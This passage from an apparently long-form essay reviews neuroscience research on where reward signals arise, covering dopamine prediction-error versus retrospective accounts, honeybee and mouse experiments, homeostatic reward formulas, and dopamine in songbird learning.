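According to the main rival to the prediction error account, dopamine does not carry a reward prediction error, even in the nucleus accumbens. In *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*, Jeong, Taylor and colleagues (2022) proposed that animals learn by looking back from an important event to find what came before it.

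Suppose that a tone sounds 100 times and sugar water follows it 10 times, and that sugar water never comes without the tone. Looking forwards, the tone is a poor predictor, because only 10% of tones lead to sugar water. Looking backwards, the link is perfect, because the tone came before every drop. An animal that has stored the backward link can work out the forward one with Bayes' rule:

P(reward after tone) = P(tone before reward) × (rate of rewards / rate of tones) = 1 × 10/100 = 0.1.

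The algorithm that Jeong and colleagues proposed also compares how often the tone comes before sugar water with how often this would happen by chance. In their account, dopamine signals that an event's cause is worth learning. This is innately true of sugar water, and it becomes true of the tone once the animal has linked the two. Simulations of this account reproduce blocking and the larger response to good surprises than to bad ones, so the classic results fit both theories.

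Jeong and colleagues therefore designed 11 tests for which the theories predict different results, and measured dopamine release in the nucleus accumbens of mice. The table lists five of the tests.

| Test | Prediction error account | Retrospective account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sugar water keeps coming at random times | Response to it shrinks slightly | Response grows | Grew |
| The wait since the last drop was longer | Smaller response | Larger response | Larger |
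| The delay after the tone goes from 3 to 9 seconds | Response to the tone shrinks | Little or no change | No significant change |
| Sugar water stops following the tone | Response to the tone disappears as licking stops | Response outlasts licking | Outlasted it |
| A second tone sounds before the first one's sugar water arrives | Dopamine dips | Dopamine rises, but less than usual | Rose less than usual |

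The first result is the hardest to explain as a prediction error. The mice had never been in an experiment, so the first drops should have been the most surprising and produced the largest errors. They licked eagerly from the first drop, so they did not need to learn that sugar water was good, but their dopamine response continued to grow.

In another test, one cue led to a second, which led to sugar water. Jeong and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons from the second cue until the sugar water came. The prediction error account implies that the mice should not have learned, but every mouse did. The retrospective account can reconcile this result with the experiment by Maes and colleagues, in which silencing dopamine at a familiar cue stopped rats from learning about a new cue before it. In this account, the silencing prevents only the link between the two cues, and an animal can still link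 the first cue directly to a reward that follows.

The predictions of a temporal-difference model depend on which situations the animal distinguishes, for example whether the tenth second of waiting counts as a different situation from the first. Jeong and colleagues concede that they could not rule out every possible way of dividing up the time, and complain that this flexibility makes the prediction error account unfalsifiable.

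### The reply and the newer tests

Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, answered with an experiment that they thought the retrospective account could not explain. They taught 30 mice that water followed odour A 75% of the time. Then 11 of the mice began to receive extra water without warning, while another group received the same extra water, but always after a new odour, C. In both groups, only half of all the water now came after odour A, so the backward link from water to odour A should have weakened equally. But licking in response to odour A fell only in the group that got water without warning. They recorded dopamine in 8 mice from that group and 5 from the other. The dopamine response fell in both groups, but much less in the one where odour C came before the extra water.

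A temporal-difference model can explain this because, when odour A appears, it subtracts the value of waiting from the value of the odour. If water may arrive at any time without warning, waiting is already fairly valuable, so odour A adds less. If odour C always comes before that water, water is at least a few seconds away throughout the wait, so waiting is worth less.

The explanation worked only when the model represented the waiting period in a suitable way. Models that ignored the period or timed it perfectly failed. The best model divided the wait into an early and a later stage, and the probability it assigned to the later stage rose as time passed. Jeong and colleagues had complained about this freedom to choose how a model represents the waiting period. Qian and colleagues partly answered the complaint by training small neural networks on the odours and water alone, without specifying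 which situations to distinguish. The networks developed similar stages and reproduced the results.

The model does not explain why the mice licked less after the unannounced water began. It gives odour A the same value as before, since water still follows the odour as often. *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning* (2026) revisits this kind of experiment and finds that licking tracks the dopamine response to the cue rather than the cue's value. If this is right, dopamine affects the animal's immediate response as well as what it learns, and licking is a poor measure of value.

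*Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning* (Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues, 2026) gave new support to the retrospective account. Mice learned that sugar water followed each of two tones, A and B, half the time. One group then heard only tone A, without sugar water, until they stopped licking. A second group had the same experience with A, but trials with tone B and its sugar water continued in between. Sugar water then stopped following B as well for a while, before the researchers went back to giving it after each tone half the time.

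The first group relearned tone A within a few trials. The second group took as long as it had the first time, and 40% of its mice never relearned. In the retrospective account, the backward link can change only when a reward arrives. The first group received no rewards while tone A was losing its effect, so the link survived. The second group kept receiving sugar water without tone A, which gradually erased the link. When the researchers silenced dopamine neurons as the sugar water arrived on B trials, mice relearned tone A quickly.

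One alternative is that mice store a separate memory for when tone A is no longer rewarded, and that the tone B trials kept them from recognising this situation. To test this, the researchers gave a third group five days of tone A alone, then separate days of tone B with sugar water. On this account, these mice should have stored the separate memory during the first five days and kept the old one intact, but they still relearned tone A slowly.

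Jeong and colleagues also responded to Qian's experiment. They argued that if a mouse treats odours A and C as similar, all the water still follows a familiar kind of odour even when C precedes the extra water, so the mouse continues to link A with water. The mice learned about C unusually fast, which suggests that they generalised from A. But the retrospective account needs generalisation as an added assumption, just as the prediction error account needs the stages of waiting.

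Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, found that mice learned more from each reward when rewards were further apart, which the prediction error does not explain by itself. Mice with about 60 seconds between trials needed an average of 94 pairings of a tone with sugar water before they licked in response to the tone. Mice with about 600 seconds between trials needed 8.8. The dopamine response to the tone appeared after 36 and 3.6 pairings respectively. Ten times the spacing therefore made each pairing count about ten times as much, and both groups took about the same total time to learn. A temporal-difference model could match this if its learning rate, α, rose in proportion to the time between rewards, but nothing in the model requires that. In the retrospective account, this proportional relationship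 follows from how rewards trigger learning.

These results make the textbook version of the prediction error account hard to defend, even in the nucleus accumbens, but they do not yet show that the retrospective account is correct. Most of the support for the retrospective account comes from Vijay Namboodiri's laboratory, which proposed it, and a temporal-difference model with better assumptions about time and context might still explain the data.

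Both accounts need something innate that marks sugar water as important before the mouse has learned anything, so the search for a reward signal doesn't depend much on which is right. But the retrospective account treats punishments as important events too, so the dopamine signal would not indicate whether an event was good or bad. If that account is right, dopamine is even less of a reward signal than a prediction error would be.

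### One overall score

*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) argues that the brain does not combine everything that matters to an animal into one number. The brain could do this somewhere else even if dopamine neurons do not carry the reward. The paper replies to David Silver and colleagues, who had proposed that maximising a single reward is enough to produce all the abilities we associate with intelligence.

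Vamplew and colleagues rule out dopamine as the brain's single reward signal because they take it to signal an error. Oxytocin and serotonin influence attachment, pleasure and motivation, but neither is likely to be involved in everything an animal learns to pursue. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, may place food, drink and other goods on a common scale. But food counts for more there when the animal is hungry, and drink when it is thirsty, so the scale's relation to the animal's needs keeps changing. They add that even if researchers did find one combined signal, it would still have evolved to serve several objectives.

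The changing exchange rate is weaker evidence against a single reward than it seems, because a reward function can take hunger and thirst as inputs and still output one number. Similarly, a robot's reward function could give charging a lower value when the battery is full, and the robot would still have a single reward.

Their mathematical argument is better but narrower. Suppose an animal can go to one place with 10 units of food, another with 10 units of water, or a third with 4 of each. If it gives food and water a weight of one half each, the three places score 5, 5 and 4. With any other weights that add up to 1, one of the first two places scores more than 5, while the third still scores 4. No weighted sum will send the animal to the third place, even if it needs both food and water to survive. A rule that scores each place by the amount of whichever is scarcer there would send it to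 the third place. That rule also produces a single number, so the example rules out weighted sums but not all ways of combining food and water into one score.

Nobody has shown that the brain has a single score of either kind. Turner told Collman that several feedback signals would work as well as one number, and the robot with separate scores for its battery and collisions shows that learning does not require adding the scores together. But those signals must evaluate behaviour, and neither action errors nor links between neutral events evaluate it.

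Without a total, it is also harder to say that a person is misaligned with their reward system. Someone who skips lunch to help a friend may do badly on a signal that tracks food and well on one that tracks company. Whether they have done badly overall depends on how the two signals are weighted, and the brain may have no fixed weighting. Turner could still say that the person failed to pursue a particular signal, but he would have to specify which one. One signal that passes the test is enough for Collman's "a reward", but speaking of "the reward" would also require finding where the brain combines such signals, or showing that there is only one.

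## Where innate reward is computed

Dopamine neurons respond to juice before a monkey has learned anything about it, so their inputs must supply the reward term, r, in the prediction error. The source of r would be a better candidate for a reward signal than dopamine. In mammals, the search for this source involves many brain regions, but one experiment in honeybees nearly narrowed it to a single cell.

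### A reward neuron in the honeybee

A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons in a cubic millimetre, and researchers can recognise some of them individually from bee to bee. One of these, VUMmx1, has its cell body in a cluster of neurons below the main brain. It gets input from cells that taste sugar, and its branches reach all the main regions that process odours. It releases octopamine, a chemical relative of noradrenaline.

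To study how bees learn about odours, researchers strap a bee into a small tube and leave it without food overnight. If they touch its antennae with sugar water, the bee sticks out its tongue by reflex. It does not do this for an unfamiliar odour, but after the odour has been followed by sugar, often just once, the bee will stick out its tongue for the odour alone.

Hammer (1993), in *An identified neuron mediates the unconditioned stimulus in associative olfactory learning*, replaced the sugar with an electric current that made VUMmx1 fire. Bees that smelled an odour just before the current learned to respond to that odour. Menzel (2022), in *In Search for the Retrievable Memory Trace in an Insect Brain*, reports that the bees did not learn when the current came before the odour. The order would have made little difference if the current had simply made the bees readier to stick out their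 tongues at anything.

VUMmx1 meets the first condition for a reward signal because it responds to sugar with a long burst of firing. It meets at least half of the third, because a burst strengthens the response to the odour that came before it. Hammer's experiment did not test whether a pause in firing would weaken that response. VUMmx1 also meets the fourth condition, because the experiment showed that its activity can substitute for sugar.

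Blocking receptors with drugs gives less specific evidence. *Roles of octopaminergic and dopaminergic neurons in appetitive and aversive memory recall* describes experiments in crickets in which drugs that block octopamine receptors impaired learning about cues for water, while drugs that block dopamine receptors impaired learning about cues for salt, which served as a punishment. But octopamine blockers act on the signals from all octopamine neurons, so they cannot show what any one neuron does.

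VUMmx1 fails the second condition. Menzel reports that after training, the neuron fires more to the odour and less to expected sugar. He compares this with the same change in monkey dopamine neurons and says that VUMmx1 codes a prediction error, but he also concludes that it represents the reward function. Under the working test it cannot do both, and the recordings favour the prediction error. The r term must then come from the neuron's inputs, and the cells that taste sugar are the obvious candidates.

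Taste is a better candidate for the reward signal in a foraging bee than in a person, whose liking for sweetness depends on hunger. Menzel notes that a forager stays motivated to sample food and learn about it even when well fed, because it collects nectar for the whole colony. Sweetness may have nearly the same effect at every flower, so a bee might need little more than its taste cells to compute this reward.

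The chemical that carries the reward signal seems to matter less than the connections of the neurons that release it. In bees, dopamine appears to help with learning about punishment but not about sugar. In fruit flies, different dopamine neurons serve each kind of learning, and some octopamine neurons work by activating dopamine neurons.

### What feeds the dopamine neurons

In mammals, the simplest circuit for a prediction error would have one group of neurons that signals the reward and another that signals the expected reward. Dopamine neurons would subtract the second signal from the first. If the brain worked this way, researchers could find r by tracing the first group's fibres.

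There is good evidence for the second group. *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* reviews recordings from inhibitory neurons among the dopamine neurons of the midbrain. Their firing depends on how much reward the animal expects and changes little when the reward arrives or is omitted. When researchers controlled these neurons with light, the effect on nearby dopamine neurons was subtractive, as the formula requires.

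In 2016 Ju Tian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues looked for both signals in the neurons that connect directly to dopamine neurons. They used a modified rabies virus, which spreads backwards from dopamine neurons to their immediate inputs and makes those inputs sensitive to light. They recorded nearly 2,000 neurons in seven brain areas while mice learned which odours led to water, and identified about 200 as inputs because they fired promptly after a flash of light.

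Several areas of the mice's brains carried information about both reward and expectation, often in the same neuron. The great majority of the inputs responded to an odour that predicted water, and some already carried part of a prediction error. *Minimal Circuit Model of Reward Prediction Error Computations* assigns expectation and actual reward to separate excitatory inputs, but acknowledges that these recordings leave that assignment in doubt.

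This makes it unlikely that one bundle of fibres carries r to the dopamine neurons, but r could still be present in the inputs as a whole. Suppose one neuron fires at 10 + r − V/2 and another at 10 + r + V/2, where V is the expected reward. An unexpected roll with a score of 8 makes both fire at 18. If the newcomer fully expects the roll, the first fires at 14 and the second at 22. Neither neuron alone signals the reward, but their rates add up to 36 in both cases, so a cell that added them would have a reward signal.

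However, the total would count as a reward signal only if something in the brain used it. To test this, a researcher would have to change the total without changing the difference between the two neurons, which is much harder than silencing a single group of cells.

Amo, Uchida and Watabe-Uchida (2023), in *Glutamate inputs send prediction error of reward but not negative value*, measured many inputs at once by making the dopamine neurons of mice produce a protein that glows when glutamate, the brain's main excitatory chemical, reaches them. The response to water was smaller when water was more likely, and glutamate fell when expected water did not come. If these excitatory inputs carried r, the glow should have been equally strong whether or not the mouse expected water.

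Amo and colleagues then trained mice on a sequence of two odours, the second of which led to water. The excitatory inputs to dopamine neurons responded most strongly to the second odour when it came without warning, less when an earlier odour made it 50% likely, and least when an earlier odour made it certain. Temporal-difference errors follow the same pattern. The inputs therefore already reflect much of the calculation that many models place in the dopamine neurons.

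Two of the same researchers had taken a different view six years earlier. *Neural circuitry of reward prediction error* (Watabe-Uchida, Eshel and Uchida, 2017), a review of the field, concluded that dopamine neurons calculate the error themselves rather than passively inherit it. The newer results don't entirely overturn this, because unpleasant events increased glutamate but reduced dopamine, so dopamine neurons must still combine excitation with inhibition from elsewhere.

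The glowing protein also adds up the glutamate from very many connections, so a small group of fibres carrying only r could be among them without showing up in the total. But the results rule out the idea that the excitatory inputs together carry r and the inhibitory inputs carry the expectation.

### Signals from the gut and the blood

Cells further upstream detect sugar or water inside the body. They develop without learning, so they are a natural place to look for innate reward.

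In 2008 Ivan de Araujo and colleagues showed that mice can learn to like sugar without tasting it. Their mice lacked a protein needed to detect sweetness. After drinking from bottles of water and sugar water, these mice came to prefer the sugar water. They did not come to prefer sucralose, a sweetener without usable calories. Drinking sugar also raised dopamine in their ventral striatum. Some signal that arises after swallowing must therefore be able to train behaviour.

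In 2018 Wenfei Han, de Araujo and colleagues traced one such signal along the vagus nerve, which connects the gut to the brainstem. They made vagal neurons from the upper gut sensitive to light and let mice switch on the light. Mice worked to stimulate the neurons on the right side, but not those on the left. Stimulating the right side also released dopamine in the striatum and made the mice prefer flavours and places paired with it.

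Stimulation alone can show that a pathway is able to train behaviour, but it doesn't show that sugar normally works through that pathway. In 2020 Hwei-Ee Tan, Charles Zuker and colleagues silenced neurons in the mouse brainstem that respond to sugar in the gut. The mice could still taste sweetness, but they did not develop the usual preference for sugar over an artificial sweetener. When the researchers activated these neurons, the mice came to prefer a flavour they had previously liked less. The neurons therefore meet the fourth condition under both silencing and activation.

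They also meet the first condition. The second condition is that the response to sugar stays the same once a mouse expects it, and these experiments did not establish whether it does. The third is also uncertain, because a very full mouse might respond differently. "The vagus nerve" is too broad a name for any reward signal here, since the nerve also carries information about fullness and sickness.

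Water even more clearly separates what an animal tastes from what its body gains. In 2022 James Grove, Zachary Knight and colleagues recorded dopamine neurons in thirsty mice. Some neurons responded as the water rehydrated the mouse's body, tens of minutes after it drank. Others responded to nutrients in the gut. Information about the body's fluid balance reached the dopamine neurons through the hypothalamus.

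The mice learned to prefer whichever of two fluids rehydrated them better, even when nothing else about the fluids could explain the preference. Silencing dopamine neurons after the mice had finished drinking prevented this learning. The pathway from the hypothalamus is therefore a promising place to find r for water. The result also makes credit assignment harder to explain, because the brain must connect a change in the blood with a drink the animal took many minutes earlier.

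### Reward as a fall in need

In 2014 Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin proposed a formula for the reward function behind signals like these. They started from homeostasis, the process by which an animal keeps quantities such as its temperature and energy stores near suitable levels. They called each of these levels a set point. The animal's drive, D, measures how far its body is from all its set points, and reward is the amount by which an outcome reduces the drive:

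r = D(before) − D(after).

Keramati and Gutkin allowed several ways of measuring distance. Squared distance is the simplest for an example. Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and an animal eats two units of food.

| Energy before | Energy after | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 8 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The same food has a reward value of 20 for a very hungry animal, 4 for a slightly hungry one and −4 for a full one. So a single innate rule explains why the newcomer's fifth roll is less rewarding than the first, even though what the newcomer has learned about rolls hasn't changed.

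The formula can also combine different needs into one number without giving each a fixed weight. Suppose an animal's levels of food and water are both 5, with set points of 10, so its total drive is 25 + 25 = 50. A place with 10 units of food and no water would bring the levels to 15 and 5, leaving the drive at 50, for a reward of 0. A place with 4 units of each would bring both levels to 9 and the drive to 2, for a reward of 48. The animal therefore goes to the balanced place. In the example from Vamplew and colleagues, no weighted sum of food and water could make it do so.

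Under this formula, an animal gains nothing by starving itself to make its next meal more rewarding, because becoming hungry counts as a negative reward. Going from level 8 to level 4 raises the drive from 4 to 36, which gives a reward of −32. Going back to 8 gives 32, so the total is zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later gain counts as only 28.8, and the round trip has a net reward of −3.2.

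Discounting closes the loophole and also makes the drive levels along the way matter. Without it, this reward has the same form as the hints that Ng and colleagues studied, with the negative of the drive as Φ. The total reward would then depend only on the first and last drive levels, and a long period of starvation in between would not reduce it. Keramati and Gutkin proved that an animal that maximises its total discounted reward also minimises its total discounted drive, so collecting reward and staying healthy become the same task.

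The activity of hunger neurons in the hypothalamus matches part of this account. These neurons are active when an animal lacks food, so their firing resembles D. In 2015 Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues activated them while mice consumed one flavour, and the mice came to avoid that flavour. When the researchers silenced the neurons in hungry mice, the mice came to prefer the flavour paired with the silencing. A rise in the signal therefore worked as a punishment and a fall worked as a reward.

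If this is right, researchers who look for a burst of firing at each reward may miss the reward signal, which could be a drop in activity that has been high for hours. The burst might first appear in cells that compare the current level of activity with the recent level.

The formula's weakness is that animals learn from the first mouthfuls of food, long before the body's stores change. Keramati and Gutkin therefore assumed that the brain estimates the benefit of food from its taste and smell. Saccharin could then be rewarding because it produces a wrong estimate. But if an animal learns which tastes go with which benefits, part of the reward calculation is no longer innate. The sweet-blind mice show that signals from the gut can correct or replace the estimate.

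### A lever that rats suddenly wanted

In 2013 Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge tested how rats respond when a new bodily need changes the value of something they have already learned about. They trained the rats with two levers. Soon after one lever appeared, the rats got a squirt of sugar water in the mouth, and after the other, a squirt of water about as salty as the Dead Sea. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and shrink away from the salt lever.

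The researchers then gave the rats, which had never lacked salt before, drugs that rapidly depleted their sodium. The next day, when the salt lever appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it about as eagerly as they did the sugar lever. No salt came during the test, so the rats had no chance to discover that it now tasted good.

In the simple temporal-difference algorithm, the lever's value is a stored number. Every squirt of salt had made that number more negative, and only a better experience could raise it. The rats must therefore have learned specifically that the lever led to a salty taste. Something then evaluated that expected taste according to the body's current needs.

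Planning could explain how the rats linked the lever to the taste, but planning from experience could not have given salt a positive value, because every salty squirt they remembered had been unpleasant. A rule that makes salt good for a body short of sodium must have been innate. The homeostatic formula gives salt a positive value in that state. The experiment is stronger evidence of an innate reward function than any preference an animal might have acquired gradually.

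### Learning and steering

Byrnes uses the salt experiment to illustrate his division of the brain into learning and steering subsystems. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* (last revised in January 2026), he puts more than 90% of the brain in the learning subsystem, including the cortex, striatum, hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. The learning subsystem learns "from scratch", meaning it begins life with nothing useful stored, like an empty memory or a neural network with random connections. Genes still specify how it learns.

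This division makes it hard to explain how an innate circuit could evaluate a thought. The learning subsystem may represent a lever, a bakery or a friend, but genes cannot specify in advance which cells will represent them, so the innate circuit has no way to interpret the thought.

Byrnes proposes that part of the learning subsystem learns to predict signals that innate circuits do recognise, such as the taste of salt. Each time the rat tastes salt, that signal corrects the prediction. When the rat later sees the lever, the steering subsystem receives the prediction that salt is coming and combines it with the body's need for sodium. The result is bad if the rat has enough sodium and good if it is deprived, even though the rule and what the rat learned about the lever stay the same.

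Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* presents this division favourably and connects it to an older proposal that evolution built many specific training objectives for different parts of the cortex. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, offer more direct evidence for the division, based on the types of cells in each region.

Over the past decade, researchers have learned to sort neurons by which genes are active in each one. In 2023, Zizhen Yao and colleagues published an atlas of the whole mouse brain that divides about 4 million cells into some 5,300 groups. Researchers have found the greatest variety of neurons deep in the brain, in regions such as the hypothalamus and brainstem, even though the cortex and cerebellum contain most of the brain's neurons.

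Chen and Macosko describe the pattern with a power law, in which the number of cell types is proportional to the number of neurons raised to some power a. They report that a is below 1 for the learning subsystem and above 1 for the steering subsystem. For illustration, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about twice as many types if a were 0.3, and about 12.6 times as many if a were 1.1.

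One explanation for the difference is that the subsystems have different functions. A general learning method can become more powerful with more copies of the same parts, as artificial neural networks do when engineers enlarge them. The human cortex doubled in size compared with the chimpanzee's in about 6 million years, which is easier to explain if evolution mostly added copies. But copying a thirst circuit doesn't produce an itch circuit, because each innate drive needs its own inputs and effects, and often its own cells.

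Chen and Macosko call the steering subsystem the organism's reward function and compare it to the rule in the chess program AlphaZero that gives +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. They cite rodent experiments in which stimulating particular cells produced thirst, itch or nausea, and cases of people who felt despair or shame when doctors stimulated the midbrain or hypothalamus. There is little other direct evidence from humans, and these cases don't show whether the feelings trained anything.

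The cell types support the claim that genes specify these regions in detail, but they are much weaker evidence that the regions compute reward. Chen and Macosko's example of a complicated innate circuit is the one for swallowing, which coordinates dozens of muscles with breathing. Such a circuit needs special cells but doesn't have to evaluate behaviour. The retina also has dozens of cell types and is not considered a reward function. Calling the whole steering subsystem the reward function therefore extends the term to a lot of machinery that only keeps the animal alive.

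The paper is also not independent support for Byrnes's theory, because Chen and Macosko thank him for the idea of the two subsystems and for help during the writing. Their interpretation of the cell atlases depends on his theory, although the atlases themselves come from other work that does not rely on it.

### Where the border blurs

Innate and learned signals mix on both sides of Byrnes's border. Dopamine neurons are in the midbrain, which is part of the steering subsystem, but their signals depend on predictions from the striatum. Tian and colleagues found that the inputs these neurons receive from the hypothalamus also carry information about expected reward. A researcher who assumed that activity in a steering region was innate would often be wrong.

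Some steering regions may also learn. In 2017 Melissa Sharpe, Geoffrey Schoenbaum and colleagues silenced a group of inhibitory neurons in the lateral hypothalamus of rats whenever a cue for food was on. The rats had trouble learning that the cue predicted food. Sharpe has since argued that neuroscientists underestimate this region when they treat it as a set of switches for innate drives.

Chen and Macosko accept that the steering subsystem changes during life. Puberty, body fat and social rank can all alter the relative strength of an animal's drives. They compare these changes to a program updating a few variables, and changes in the cortex to a network being trained. The program comparison may fit puberty, but it does not easily fit a region that learns about particular cues.

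Hunger neurons pose a more serious problem for the search for r. In 2015 Yiming Chen, Zachary Knight and colleagues found that these neurons become less active within seconds when a hungry mouse sees food, before it eats. Later work showed that they soon become active again unless nutrients reach the gut. If a fall in their activity is the reward, some of the reward comes at the sight of food. To the extent that the mouse had to learn what food looks like and what eating it does, learning has moved the signal from the meal to the sight of food, much as it moves the dopamine burst from the juice to the tone.

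One reply is that the neurons combine an innate measurement of need with a learned forecast, and that only the measurement is part of r. This is reasonable, but then even the hunger neurons don't provide a pure reward signal. Byrnes can also reply that the border is between two kinds of computation and only roughly matches the anatomy. The test would then be whether experience with food changes the rule that evaluates food, or only the predictions that the rule receives. In the salt experiment, the rule for sodium passes this test, since the rats applied it without having had a chance to learn it.

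It is harder to say where the reward for curiosity is computed. An animal may find it rewarding to see something it failed to predict, but the cortex probably makes most of those predictions. The steering subsystem could contain an innate rule that rewards surprise, or the reward could arise from how the cortex itself works. Either way, the same sight becomes less rewarding as the animal learns to predict it. The reward can still meet the second condition, which allows a reward to depend on learning elsewhere. But if the reward also makes the animal look longer and so predict better, it depends partly on learning that it drives, and it becomes difficult to separate from the learner.

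## Learned standards, money and goals as rewards

Other rewards besides curiosity also depend on what an animal has learned. A young male zebra finch memorises the song of an adult male, its tutor, and then practises for weeks until its own song resembles the one it remembers. It is not given food for singing a syllable well. *Correctness is its own reward* (2025) infers that such a learner has to build its own reward function by comparing what it hears with what it was aiming for.

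If the bird's brain scores practice against a memory, then learning has set part of the scoring rule. The second condition for a reward signal allows this as long as practice does not change the memory, because the condition only requires that the signal not be set by the learning it drives.

### Dopamine in singing birds

Gadagkar, Puzerey and colleagues, in *Dopamine neurons encode performance error in singing birds* (2016), recorded 125 midbrain neurons in 26 zebra finches. A computer detected one chosen syllable and, on about 44% of renditions, played a 50-millisecond snippet of song-like sound over it, so that the bird heard what sounded like its own mistake.

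Seventeen neurons reacted. Their firing fell by an average of 75% after a distorted syllable. When the syllable was not distorted, their firing rose by 77% at the time the snippet would have started. The researchers identified 14 neurons that project to Area X, the part of the striatum that finches need for learning song, and 13 behaved this way. Nearly all the neurons on that path release dopamine.

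When the researchers played recordings of the bird's song while it was not singing, the neurons responded equally to distorted and clean versions. The snippet was therefore not simply unpleasant, but counted as bad only when the bird was trying to sing something else.

In ten birds, Gadagkar and colleagues distorted one syllable about half the time and another about a fifth of the time. Suppose a clean syllable scores 1 and a distorted one scores 0, and the bird has learned how often each syllable is distorted.

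| | Distorted half the time | Distorted a fifth of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Error after a clean syllable | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 |
| Measured rise in firing | 67% | 22% |
| Error after a distorted syllable | 0 − 0.5 = −0.5 | 0 − 0.8 = −0.8 |
| Measured fall in firing | 59% | 63% |

The rises fit a prediction error well, but the falls are nearly the same size for large and small disappointments, much as they are in the dopamine neurons of other animals.

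The Simons Foundation's *How Practice Makes Perfect* (2017) attributes the result to the bird's brain comparing the syllable with both the remembered song and a prediction based on recent practice. Only the match with the remembered song could be r. The dopamine signal also includes the prediction, so it fails the second condition, as it does in monkeys.

The signal seems able to train song. When the researchers distorted only the low-pitched versions of a syllable, the birds began to sing it higher, and distorting the high-pitched versions had the opposite effect. Other laboratories have raised the pitch of a syllable by stimulating dopamine fibres in Area X whenever the bird happened to sing it high.

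### Young birds and their own future song

Kasdin, Duffy and colleagues (2025), in *Natural behaviour is learned through dopamine-mediated reinforcement*, followed six young male birds as they learned to sing. The birds lived with their parents until they were about 47 days old, then alone. From day 61 to day 100, the researchers recorded every song along with the dopamine released in Area X.

The researchers took 124 acoustic measurements of each rendition of a syllable and calculated how far it was from the adult version, which the same bird sang after day 90. A rendition counted as good if it was closer to the adult version than the previous 11 had been on average. Dopamine rose after the best tenth of renditions for 24 of the 25 syllables, and fell after the worst tenth for all 25. The same rendition came with less dopamine if the recent ones had been good, as it should if dopamine signals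 a prediction error.

Dopamine also predicted how the song would change. For each block of 150 renditions, Kasdin and colleagues found the acoustic change that accompanied the largest increase in dopamine. Over the next few hundred renditions, the song tended to change in that direction.

Scoring a song by its distance from the bird's own adult version raises the problem of circularity again. If dopamine rose after arbitrary sounds and reinforced them, the adult song would come to consist of those sounds. Renditions closer to the adult song would then have come with more dopamine, even if nothing in the brain had compared them with a memory. But when a bird was adding an element of the tutor's syllable to its own, renditions with the element came with more dopamine than renditions without it, which counts against this explanation.

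Kasdin and colleagues acknowledge that they did not change dopamine during development, so they have not shown that it causes the learning. Xiao and Roberts (2026), in *Striatal Dopamine at Learned Sequence Boundaries Sustains Birdsong*, blocked dopamine signalling in adult birds at the start of each song sequence, and the song gradually deteriorated. This shows that the birds need dopamine to keep their song, but the signal may help to start the song rather than evaluate it.

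### Where the standard comes from

Finches usually memorise the tutor's song by about day 35, before most of their practice. Kasdin's birds kept improving for weeks without a tutor, so the standard they were working towards must already have been in place. This is good but indirect evidence that practice does not set the standard. Nobody has found where the brain stores the song or how it compares the bird's own singing with it, so researchers can't check whether the stored song stays the same.

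The dopamine signal that seems to help store this standard is different from the one that uses it. *Fluorescent Biosensors for Neurotransmission and Neuromodulation* describes an experiment on why young finches copy a live tutor but not a loudspeaker. A live tutor's song caused neurons from the periaqueductal grey, a midbrain region, to release dopamine in an area that controls song, while a recording did not. When the researchers artificially activated this pathway during a recording, the birds learned from it.

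Part of the standard a zebra finch uses to judge its song is innate. In 2016 Makoto Araki and colleagues reported that zebra finches raised by Bengalese finches learned their foster parents' syllables but sang them with the silent gaps typical of zebra finches. Even so, a finch with a different tutor would score the same syllable differently. The match with the tutor's song can therefore be a reward signal without being a primary reward, which has to be innate.

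### Goals set by instruction

People can adopt a standard much faster than a finch can. McDougle, Ballard and colleagues (2020), in *Executive function supports single-shot endowment of value to arbitrary transient goals*, used abstract patterns as feedback instead of familiar rewards. Each pattern served as a goal only once, so nobody could have learned to like it. People still learned which actions led to the goal patterns, and brain scans showed reward-like responses in regions that receive dopamine. The final version, *Executive Function Assigns Value to Novel Goal-Congruent Outcomes* (2022), suggests that the prefrontal cortex, which helps keep a goal in mind, shapes these responses.

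Molinaro and Collins (2026), in *Reward function compression facilitates goal-dependent reinforcement learning*, tested what makes this kind of learning hard. People had to learn which of three keys went with each of six pictures. In some blocks, a correct answer earned a point. In others, each trial began with two abstract patterns labelled "Goal" and "Nongoal", and a correct answer made the goal pattern appear.

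The 54 participants learned better from points than from goal patterns, even when the goal pattern stayed the same for a whole block. They learned less as the number of pairs of patterns in a block rose from one to four, although only one pair mattered on any trial. They also had to press a separate key to collect each goal pattern, and did this about as accurately as they collected points, so they knew when they had reached the goal.

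In another experiment, with 51 people, each block used the same number of goal figures, but the rule for recognising them was either simple or complicated. A simple rule might make every filled figure a goal, while a complicated one might require people to combine shape, colour and filling. People learned better with the simple rule. Molinaro and Collins propose that people first hold the goal in working memory, the small store for current thoughts, and with practice turn it into a simple rule in long-term memory, which lets them score outcomes with less effort.

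Goals of this kind can meet the second condition, because the experimenter's instruction determines which pattern counts as success, and learning the keys does not change that. Molinaro and Collins call them a third class of rewards, alongside innate rewards and those learned by association. But people have long experience of being thanked for doing what someone asks, so a goal pattern may be just a new sign of something they already expect to be good. Rigoli (2026), in *On the origin of the reward function*, makes a similar point about laboratory tasks in general, where success may matter to people only because it relieves boredom or impresses the experimenter.

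Participants might also have seen the goal appear, inferred that the key was correct, and remembered it, without any signal strengthening the choice. The brain scans make this less likely to be the full explanation, but they cannot show that the brain response caused the learning.

A person's own goals are harder to classify than an experimenter's. If people could make any outcome their goal, they could reward themselves for anything. Under Sutton and Barto's rule, the goal would then be inside the agent, because the agent could change it at will.

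### A brainwave for meeting a goal

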